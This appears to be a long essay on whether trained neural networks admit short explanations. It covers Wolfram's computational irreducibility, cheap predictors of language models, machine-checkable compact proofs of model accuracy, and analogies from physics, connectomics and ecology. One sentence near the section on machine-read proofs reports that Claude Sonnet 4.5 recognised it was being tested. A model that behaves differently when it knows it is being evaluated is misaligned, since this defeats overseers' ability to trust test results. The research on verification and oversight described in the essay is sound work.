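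Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated, typically irreducible computations that "happen to work", rather than building structured mechanisms. We can trace every step of such a computation, but we should not expect a human-level explanation of the whole. He does allow that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility. The smooth curves of falling loss during training may be one, but he doubts that such regularities will necessarily explain how a network processes information.

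Wolfram's experiments show that training can find solutions with no obvious mechanism, but they don't show that those solutions are irreducible. He infers irreducibility from how complicated the solutions look, which can be misleading. Networks trained to do modular multiplication also looked disorganized until researchers wrote the numbers as powers of a single base and ordered them by exponent.

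Even if a network's computation were irreducible, its mechanism could still be readable. Rule 30 may be irreducible, yet its mechanism can be described in one sentence. Wolfram suspects in *A New Kind of Science* that the rules behind complex behaviour are often extremely simple. His conclusion about networks therefore also depends on the premise that the computations training finds have no short description.

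His own results suggest that this depends on the training method and the task. The 50-step problem has a simple solution that uses the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but training by random changes usually doesn't find it. On a similar problem, starting from a uniform grid and always making the most helpful change led to an orderly solution. Ordinary training also produced the clock-addition network, whose method can be described on a page.

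Readable solutions can be larger than unreadable ones. Wolfram built a grid by hand to calculate the Rule 30 function, and it was easy to follow but considerably larger than the grids that random search had found.

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes neural networks as "emergent orders", which, like markets, develop without a central designer. He argues that such orders are almost always inscrutable or, put another way, computationally irreducible. He expects networks to become fairly, perhaps very, predictable but never perfectly explainable, and he warns that regulations demanding perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

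The warning may be right, but a system without a designer isn't necessarily irreducible. Nobody designs a crystal, one of Ball's own examples of emergent order, yet a small repeating unit describes nearly all of its structure and lets us predict where the next atom will go. We need experiments to find out whether a trained network is more like a crystal or more like Rule 30.

### The cost of one forward pass

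Wolfram's definition concerns processes that can run for any number of steps, but a language model does a fixed amount of work to choose one token. It performs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations, plus some extra for attention when the text is long. A person doing one operation a second would need about 4,400 years to finish them, while specialized chips take a fraction of a second.

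A large enough table of stored answers would predict the output of any network with a limited input length faster than running the network, so no such network is strictly irreducible. Nobody could build such a table for a language model, so a sensible definition of irreducibility has to limit the predictor's size as well as its running time. The useful question is how accurately a predictor of a given size and running time can match the network on a given range of inputs.

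Nobody knows whether a large language model's outputs can be predicted with less computation than running the model. As with K(f), failing to find such a method is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Long answers and agents

Long answers come closer to Wolfram's case, because the model adds each new token to its input before choosing the next. Wolfram compares a simplified transformer to a tag system, which repeatedly removes symbols from the start of a sequence and adds others at the end. Tag systems can behave in extremely complex ways.

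Small prediction errors also add up over a long answer. If a low-compute predictor independently gets each token right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly, but only about one chance in 23,000 of reproducing 1,000.

People often need to predict only a model's final answer. A model may write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it outputs 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but a pocket calculator can predict that answer immediately if the model makes no mistake.

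Even if the model carries out an irreducible process, a simpler program may predict its output with far less computation. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights correctly writes out 1,000 steps of Rule 30 from a single 1, using one token per cell. It writes about a million tokens and performs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A short program can calculate the same cells with a few million operations. If Rule 30 is irreducible, the program can't skip steps, but it uses far fewer operations per step than the model does.

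A model with unlimited space for notes could in principle run any program, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. But this limit concerns the hardest cases. As Wolfram says of automata, knowing that a system can run any program doesn't tell us how long it takes to work out what happens from one particular starting condition.

Agents that browse the web or use software are harder to predict because their next action depends on what they find. Even an exact copy of an agent could not predict the agent's response to a web page without knowing what the page contains. Missing information also limits forecasts of chaotic systems. Wolfram distinguishes it from irreducibility, which remains even when the predictor knows everything about the system.

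### Predicting a summary

It may be possible to predict a summary of a system without predicting every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea, called coarse-graining, on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a simplified value, and looked for a rule that would update those values directly. Summarizing a row and then running the new rule had to give exactly the same result as running the original rule and then summarizing.

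They found such a rule for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, in which every stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends until it disappears.

An exact summary can also be almost useless. Rule 110 can run any program given the right starting row, and Israeli and Goldenfeld regard it as the only one of the 256 rules with a proof of irreducibility. They found a summary of it that records only where the pattern 01010 fills a block. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the summary can always be predicted correctly, but only because it is all zeros after one step.

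Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether more computing power would have helped. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost every automaton has an exact summary if the blocks are large enough. However, that summary may not answer any question people have about the automaton.

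Some small networks have summaries that let one predict their answers without running them. The three-dimensional core of Schiffman's four-symbol transformers follows a simple rule of its own, so one could predict the answers by tracking only three numbers.

### Cheap predictors of language models

For large models, the most practical shortcut is a smaller model. Many companies use a method called speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If each guess is right with probability a and the small model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

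(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted, each pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The method works because many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase. The large model still has to check every guess, because the small model's output doesn't reliably show which guesses are wrong.

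A probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's activations, can sometimes predict an answer accurately before the network has finished, even if researchers can't explain how the network produces it. How much computation this saves depends on how early the information appears. The direction that controls singular and plural verbs in Qwen2.5 was in layer 62 of 64, so reading it there would save only about 3% of the layers. Google DeepMind's team could read an athlete's sport from Pythia 2.8B much earlier in the calculation, although they could not explain how the model retrieved it.

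A network's failures can be easier to predict than its answers. Wen and colleagues identify sums at risk of error by calculating their "carry potential", which takes a few additions, while Qwen3-4B performs about 8 billion operations per token it writes. Understanding a mechanism can also help predict failures. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake that ordinary models also make.

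Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, take even less computation. They can predict a model's average loss before anyone trains it, from quantities such as its number of weights and the amount of training text, but they don't predict individual outputs. Similarly, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in Rule 30's centre column are 1s, so "about half" is an excellent prediction of the total but doesn't help predict any particular cell.

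Suppose we correctly predict that a model will get 900 of 1,000 test questions right. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose the 100 it gets wrong, and if the mistakes follow no pattern, specifying them takes another 464 bits. With only 1,000 questions, we can easily run the model to find out which ones it misses. Predictors that take little compute matter most for questions about far more inputs than anyone could test, such as whether a model would ever help someone make a weapon, but a low average error is not enough to answer those questions.

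## Explanations a machine can check, and their size

A proof can establish a fact about more inputs than anyone could test, and an explanation of the network can reduce the computation the proof needs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this to measure explanations. They turn an explanation into a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. A better explanation should raise the guaranteed accuracy, shorten the calculation, or both.

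### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a network's weights and outputs a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never too high:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy over all possible inputs

The argument is short compared with the record of running C, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

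Some proofs require no understanding of the network. C can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, or it can output zero, which is always a valid lower bound on accuracy and takes no computation. C can also test half of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which takes half the computation and gives a bound about half as high. An explanation is useful if it gives a higher bound than these proofs for the same computation. A proof is compact if checking it takes less computation than testing every input.

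### The largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP neurons and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

All the networks work similarly. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and copies what it attends to into the output scores. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 49, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 8,000.

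The team's "cubic" proof uses only part of this account. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can cause no larger an error than the worst of them would alone. For the input 50, 12, 30, 7, the proof checks simpler inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, which have the same largest and last numbers but only one other value. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. C therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst order for each.

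Proofs that take less computation use more of the mechanism. The head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, so C can treat them all as one case and assume the worst case for them. When the second-largest number is too close to the largest, C counts the network as wrong. C can also simplify the 64 × 64 table of attention scores, because a single pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number, accounts for almost all of it.

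These are the averages for the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of 2:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers treated as one case | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Same, with worst cases added separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
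| Attention scores simplified, remainder bounded cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to test every input, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, even when the worst cases are combined carefully. If two parts of a score depend on the same number, adding their separate worst cases may mean assuming two different values for that number at once. Moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases reduced this error and raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

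The savings grow with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Random testing would estimate the average accuracy far more precisely than a proof does. The cubic proof for four numbers leaves nearly 800,000 inputs that the network might get wrong, while the networks get about 13,000 wrong on average. But the proof covers every input, including rare ones that a random sample would probably miss. It also gives a separate guarantee for each group of inputs, so one can calculate a guarantee for a different mix of inputs.

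### What unexplained dimensionality measures

The last column of the table counts the numbers that would still be needed to specify the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions about its structure were correct. Testing every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves mainly three tables of 64 × 64 entries: how much attention each input number gives to each other input number, what each input number adds to the output when the head attends to it, and what the last input number adds directly.

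This measure fell as the proofs required less computation, which supports the team's claim that shorter proofs contain more understanding. But the measure is not a description length. The network's 8,320 weights already describe it completely, and the cubic proof leaves about twice that many numbers unexplained. The lowest figure in the table, about 4,000, is still roughly half the number of weights.

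Gross told Daniel Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that compact proofs compress the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be larger than the network and still shorten the proof, as long as only a few features matter on each input. Compact proofs therefore measure how much work it takes to establish something about a network's behaviour, rather than how long the network's description is.

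Across all the proofs, those that used more of the mechanism tended to give lower guarantees, because they also simplified the network more. Among networks compared using the same type of proof, the guarantee was higher for those that fit the simplified account of attention more closely. A low guarantee may mean either that the explanation is inaccurate or that the proof takes very little compute to check, so the guarantee and the compute have to be judged together.

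### Small errors that add up

The largest obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation treats as noise. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. After the team removed the main pattern from each matrix, the remainders looked almost random, and multiplying them together gave only small numbers. But a proof that avoids the full multiplication has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way.

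The same problem occurs in ordinary sums. If we add 1,000 terms that are each +1 or −1 at random, the total is usually within about 60 of zero. Someone who knows only the size of the terms has to allow for a total of 1,000. In a network, the next layer can enlarge this overestimate.

In the slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for example, the leftover error can change the difference between two attention scores by at most about 1.8. A method that needs less computation, bounding the error one matrix at a time, gives a limit of 97. That is more than 50 times as large, and a proof that uses it guarantees almost nothing.

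Researchers could train networks further to suppress the noise, but Gross points out that noise for one task may be essential for another. For example, a network may store many features in nearly perpendicular directions, so that they barely interfere with each other. Random directions usually have this property, but the obvious way to verify it is to check every pair.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations that estimate errors instead of bounding them. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, an estimate of accuracy can be too high, so it can't rule out rare failures with certainty, as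 a proof can.

### From small networks to language models

In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended compact proofs to networks with MLP neurons. They studied networks that add numbers as on a clock, and found that the sum over the neurons approximates the area under a curve, as a row of thin rectangles would. The exact area is known, so a proof only has to bound the error from using a limited number of rectangles, instead of working through the neurons again for every pair of inputs.

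In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to test competing explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier studies had given different explanations of how such networks work, but neither yielded a useful guarantee.

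Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both studies had missed. In an idealized version of the network, the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair covers them all. The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the idealized network and the real one. The proof ran three times faster than testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is strong evidence for the explanation in those networks, but the other networks may contain something the explanation leaves out.

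The program that checks the proof has to give a valid guarantee even if the explanation is false, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee useless but not too high.

In all these studies, people had to devise the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. If the crosscoder were perfect, one could calculate the model's outputs directly from the features. A proof has to bound how far the real activations differ from the reconstruction after each layer l:

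error after layer l ≤ Kₗ × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

Here Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify an error. If four layers could each magnify errors tenfold, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 100.

The method gave useful bounds for individual MLP layers of a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

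Useful guarantees for whole networks have therefore been limited to small, single-layer networks trained on one mathematical task. Researchers have found circuits and readable labels in much larger models, with billions of weights. The gap exists partly because proofs have to allow for combinations of errors that may never occur.

A guarantee can also apply to a readable replacement for a network. Garrido-Merchán (2026) turns networks that choose actions into ordered lists of rules in the programming language Prolog. For environments with a finite number of states, the paper proves a machine-checkable limit on the reward lost by following the rules instead of the network.

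### The full cost of a stand-alone explanation

Compact proofs can consult the network's weights. A stricter requirement is that an explanation should work without them. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, studies explanations that take inputs, produce outputs and can be verified without access to the original model. It counts the length of everything needed to do this:

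- the rule itself
- decoders and adapters that translate inputs and outputs into the rule's terms
- selectors that determine where each rule applies
- corrections for cases the rule gets wrong
- a certificate for checking the result

The paper considers a finite record of a model's inputs and outputs. If the package reproduces the record exactly, one can compile it into a program that does the same, so the package can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. This resembles Rao's bound by K(f), but it applies to recorded behaviour instead of every possible input, and it identifies overhead that a short rule can obscure.

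Suppose a 100-byte rule matches a model on 99% of a million recorded yes-or-no answers. If the 10,000 exceptions follow no pattern, listing them takes about 10 kilobytes, a hundred times the length of the rule. If a rule applies to an arbitrary half of the inputs, the selector that specifies which half takes about a million bits, as many as listing all the answers. But a selector such as "inputs that begin with a digit" takes only a few bytes.

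The paper reports large gaps between the apparent and full lengths of explanations in experiments on various models, and it recommends that researchers report "the whole ledger, not just the visible artifact". For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' parts have short labels, but the network that selects those parts is larger than the model. A smaller selector may exist, but until someone finds one, the labels alone greatly understate the length of a working explanation.

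The theorem doesn't show that a stand-alone explanation has to be as long as the network. The shortest program that matches the record may be far smaller than the weight file, as it would be for a 140 GB network that computes parity. The size of the record also limits how long an explanation the theorem can require, since a million one-token answers fit into roughly 2 MB, however large the model is.

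Compact proofs avoid this limit because they use the network's own weights and usually establish only a summary of its behaviour. "This network is right on at least 95% of inputs" is a short claim that doesn't specify the answer for any particular input, so the proof does not have to contain a replacement for the network.

### Proofs that only machines read

If a machine can check an explanation, a person might only need to read the claim it proves. Nobody has to follow the 34 million operations in the cubic proof to understand "at least 95% accurate". The explanation could then be far longer than a book, provided a computer could check it in a reasonable time.

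Machine-checkable proofs would also make it safer to have an AI write the explanation. Gross contrasts them with OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to label neurons, where it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels. We can ask the AI for a proof that takes little computation to check and gives a strong guarantee, and a plausible but false story can't meet that target. We also don't have to trust the AI, or count the work it took to find the proof.

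Whether such a proof counts as an explanation depends on what people want from it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) allows a claim about a model to be verified by computer if the intended audience accepts that method, but also requires the explanation to be in language the audience understands. *Explanation* (2023) says that a program and its sensor data can explain a weather forecast in a formal sense, although nobody can trace the calculation step by step. By contrast, a bank clerk who refuses a loan owes the customer an explanation the customer can understand.

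One type of formal explanation for a single decision lists enough facts about the case to guarantee the decision, whatever the other facts are. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), these lists can also be far too long for people to understand. Researchers have shortened them by requiring only that the listed facts make the decision very likely.

Anyone who reads only the claim must still trust the program C and the argument that its output is never too high. Gross and colleagues wrote that argument by hand, though they could have used a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematical reasoning. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. Gross and colleagues left this gap for later work. The reader must also trust that the weights in use are the ones C checked.

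Defining the claim to be proved may be the hardest part. Unlike "the largest of four numbers", "never helps someone make a weapon" has no exact definition. Researchers could train a classifier to recognize harmful answers and prove that a model never produces an answer the classifier rejects, but the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier accepts.

A correct proof of a badly chosen claim can also mislead. A proof that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests would have been correct but would not have revealed that the model recognized that it was being tested.

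## How physics, biology and ecology explain systems too complex to describe in full

A balloon holding four litres of air contains about 10²³ molecules. Recording every position and velocity would take six numbers per molecule, nearly nine trillion times as many numbers as a 70-billion-weight model has. Yet the pressure P depends on only three quantities, the amount of gas n, its temperature T and its volume V:

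P = nRT / V

R is a constant. The formula can be this short because pressure is an average over very many similar collisions with the balloon's wall. An average over N independent, similar contributions typically varies by about 1/√N as much as a single contribution does, which is 10% as much for 100 contributions and about three trillionths as much for 10²³. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of particles, but it is still accurate for real volumes of gas. We cannot use the law to work out where any particular molecule is.

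### Details that wash out

Renormalization repeats coarse-graining, the kind of summarizing that made some cellular automata predictable, and tracks how the rules change each time. It can be applied, for example, to a long chain of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. A correlation c measures this tendency, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

1. Ignore every second magnet.
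2. The remaining magnets form a chain of the same kind, but the correlation between neighbours is now c².
3. Repeat.

If the correlation c starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. From far enough away, the magnets look independent for any starting correlation below 1.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) measures how quickly such details stop mattering. In one of its models, a particle on a line stays put or hops up to three places left or right at each time step, and seven numbers set the probability of each option. After one step, all seven matter equally. After many steps, three combinations of them dominate: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out.

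Suppose two particles start at the same place. At each step, one hops one place left or right at random. The other stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places, also left or right at random. After one step they can't be in the same place, but after 10,000 steps their positions follow nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 100 places.

The team also studied a two-dimensional grid of magnets with 13 parameters. They repeatedly ignored half of the remaining magnets, and all but two combinations of parameters mattered less at every step. The two that stayed important were the strength of the external magnetic field and how far the temperature was from the critical point, where the magnets begin to line up across the whole grid.

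Many other scientific models have the same hierarchy. A few "stiff" combinations of parameters largely determine the predictions, while the rest are "sloppy" and can change a great deal with little effect. Machta and colleagues show this pattern in models of radioactive decay and cell signalling, and in a neural network. Some combinations would take 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure as the stiffest one, and matter about 100,000 times less. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), Transtrum, Machta and colleagues suggest that this hierarchy is why people can understand a complicated world at all.

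But the hopping particle and the magnets were sloppy only when observed coarsely, and Machta and colleagues would not expect sloppiness in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. Whether a system has a short explanation can therefore depend on which questions are asked about it.

Even a short explanation may require new concepts. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, but denied that this reduces one science to another. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". His central idea is broken symmetry, in which a large system lacks a symmetry found in the laws that govern its parts. For example, the laws governing iron atoms favour no direction, but a bar magnet is magnetised in one direction.

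### Middle-number systems

Astronomers can track a few planets, and physicists can average over the molecules of a gas. In his 1975 book *An Introduction to General Systems Thinking*, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg argued that most interesting systems fall in between. These middle-number systems have too many parts to track individually and too few similar ones to average over. Weinberg expected any theory of such a system to routinely run into large irregularities.

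How hard a system is to summarize depends on more than its number of parts. A gas of 10²³ molecules is easier to summarize than a cell with thousands of kinds of protein, because the gas molecules are interchangeable, unlike the proteins.

### A radio and a microprocessor

Biologists often study systems of this middle kind. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik imagines them studying radios with their usual methods. They would obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles, and record which fault goes with which damaged part. Lazebnik thought that people understand a radio when they can fix it, and that engineers can fix radios because they share a formal language, the circuit diagram.

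In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the Atari game console's 3,510-transistor chip as it started up three games. They could record every transistor and switch off any of them.

Removing 1,565 of the transistors one at a time had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which the games use differently, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. Another method reduced all the activity to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.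 These are real features of the chip, but they reveal little about how it computes.

Computer science students learn a good short explanation of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its internal state or sends a signal elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that methods can fail even when a short explanation exists and the data are complete. The length of the full description doesn't explain the failure either, because a list of where each transistor's three terminals connect would take up about 18 kilobytes, or nine pages.

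Researchers who ablate parts of neural networks use a similar method and run a similar risk. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had performed a single operation over and over. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can choose prompts that make a network do nearly the same.

### The worm with 302 neurons

In 1986, researchers published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. According to *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), the mapping took a decade, and the team traced neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. Storing one byte for the connection from each neuron to every other would take 91 kilobytes, less than a tenth of the size of a long book.

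Forty years later, nobody can use this diagram to predict everything the worm does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models based on the wiring now reproduce specific behaviours, but that inferring function directly from structure is still an unsolved problem.

One reason is that the diagram leaves out information. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating neurons with light and recording the responses of others. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also send signals outside their synapses, the contact points that the diagram records.

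Predictions are better when researchers can record the neurons' activity. The model in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings that were not used to train it. Predicting what the worm will decide to do is a separate problem. The neurons between the senses and the muscles make those decisions together, and *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* notes that researchers know relatively little about how they do it. Individual worms also differ and can learn within a minute.

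### What the fly connectomes have added

In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male's entire central nervous system followed in September 2026.

Some predictions based on the fly's wiring have proved correct. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a type of visual neuron called Dm3, which biologists had divided into two subtypes. The connectome revealed a third, and the wiring of all three suggested that they help the fly see shapes and edges. Recordings from living flies later confirmed this.

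A whole-brain simulation from 2024 used very little detail. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that every neuron had the same settings, and that the strength of each connection was its number of synapses times one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the activity spread to neurons involved in feeding. The differences between individual neurons seem to be mostly sloppy for predicting this response, meaning that they have little effect on it. Mineault adds that a working loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome remains a research problem.

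Researchers have made progress on parts of that loop. A Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), describes a model that connects the fly's mapped neurons to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn.

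Realistic movement alone would have been weaker evidence, as *The digital sphinx* (2026) shows. It connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, but no such animal exists, and we can learn nothing about how flies walk from its wiring.

### Generality, realism and precision

Ecologists face similar limits when they model populations of many interacting species. In his 1966 paper "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology", Richard Levins argued that a manageable model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A model with every relevant detail would have too many parameters to measure, equations too hard to solve, and results that would mean nothing to us even if we could obtain them.

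Modellers therefore have to give up some generality, realism or precision. A fisheries model can make precise predictions, but only for one fish stock. Simple equations for predators and prey are general and precise but leave out much of what happens in nature. Levins preferred a third option, in which a model predicts only the direction of a change, such as whether a population will rise or fall. He recommended guarding against errors caused by the simplifications by comparing several models with different assumptions and trusting the conclusions they share.

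Descriptions of neural networks involve similar trade-offs among generality, realism and precision. A weight file is precise and realistic but describes only one network. A scaling law is general and precise but leaves out the mechanism. The finding that damaged models usually lose rare facts before common ones is general and realistic, but it doesn't specify which fact a model will lose next. Computers have weakened one of Levins's reasons for simplifying models, since anyone with the hardware can run a network exactly, but the results may still be hard to interpret.

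### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It describes training through averaged quantities and deliberately leaves out most details. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls such theories physics-like because they accept good approximations, whereas math-like theories aim for rigorous results that may hold only under idealized conditions.

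Scaling laws are the clearest parallel to the gas law. Within a family of architectures, a model's final loss follows a power law in just three numbers: training computation, amount of data, and network size. Like many early laws of physics, scaling laws came from measurement, and no theory can yet reliably calculate their exponents in advance for realistic models.

Another regularity, in the curvature of the loss during training, has a partial explanation. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it started. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at once, the curvature in the steepest direction rises to about 2/η, or about 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then stays there. Researchers can predict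 this level without knowing what the network has learned.

Theorists also study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, which they can describe by a distribution over neurons instead of a list. In one version of this limit, the network's internal features barely change during training. In another, which shrinks the network's initial output more, the network learns new features. The second version led to a practical method for choosing a large model's learning rate by testing different rates on narrower models.

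Sceptics object that decades of work have not produced a general theory, and that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success has provided many new regularities to measure, and that theories of small parts of the process are already useful. They do not expect a theory of whole language models soon.

### Which of these a trained network resembles

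The weights in each layer of an untrained network are usually independent draws from the same distribution, which makes them interchangeable, much like the molecules of a gas. Training makes them less so, as the outlying singular values in trained weight matrices show. Averages such as the loss still follow simple laws, but a particular answer may depend on details that the average leaves out.

If a model has stored a million unrelated facts, losing one lowers its average score on a test of all of them by only a millionth, so the weights that store that fact look sloppy. A short theory can therefore account for the network's average score even if there is no short description of the facts it stores.

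Much of the disagreement is about which of these counts as explaining the network. Simon and colleagues say that a theory of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they regard mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning. They hope their theory can play the role that evolution plays in biology. The theory of evolution can be stated briefly and explains why flies have eyes, but biologists still had to discover what Dm3 neurons do.

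The best argument for a shorter account of the mechanisms themselves is that different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues reason that behaviour shared by many networks should depend mainly on what they have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them. However, how similar two networks appear depends on the measure. What they have in common may also be the structure of their training data, and nobody knows how long a description of that structure would be.

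The worm is weaker evidence for pessimism than it appears, because biologists lack information about its signals and connection strengths, while interpretability researchers have every weight and can repeat any experiment exactly. In that respect a network is more like the microprocessor. But engineers built the microprocessor from a few standard modules, and nobody arranged a trained network that way.

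Biologists have also shortened their accounts by sorting neurons into types. In the fly's visual system, thousands of neurons fall into a few hundred types, because similar columns repeat across it. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in the text, but the weight file already lists them only once, so a shorter account would have to find similarities among the weights themselves. Researchers have found such similarities in networks that do clock arithmetic, where most neurons follow cosine waves, but a list of unrelated founding years has no such pattern.
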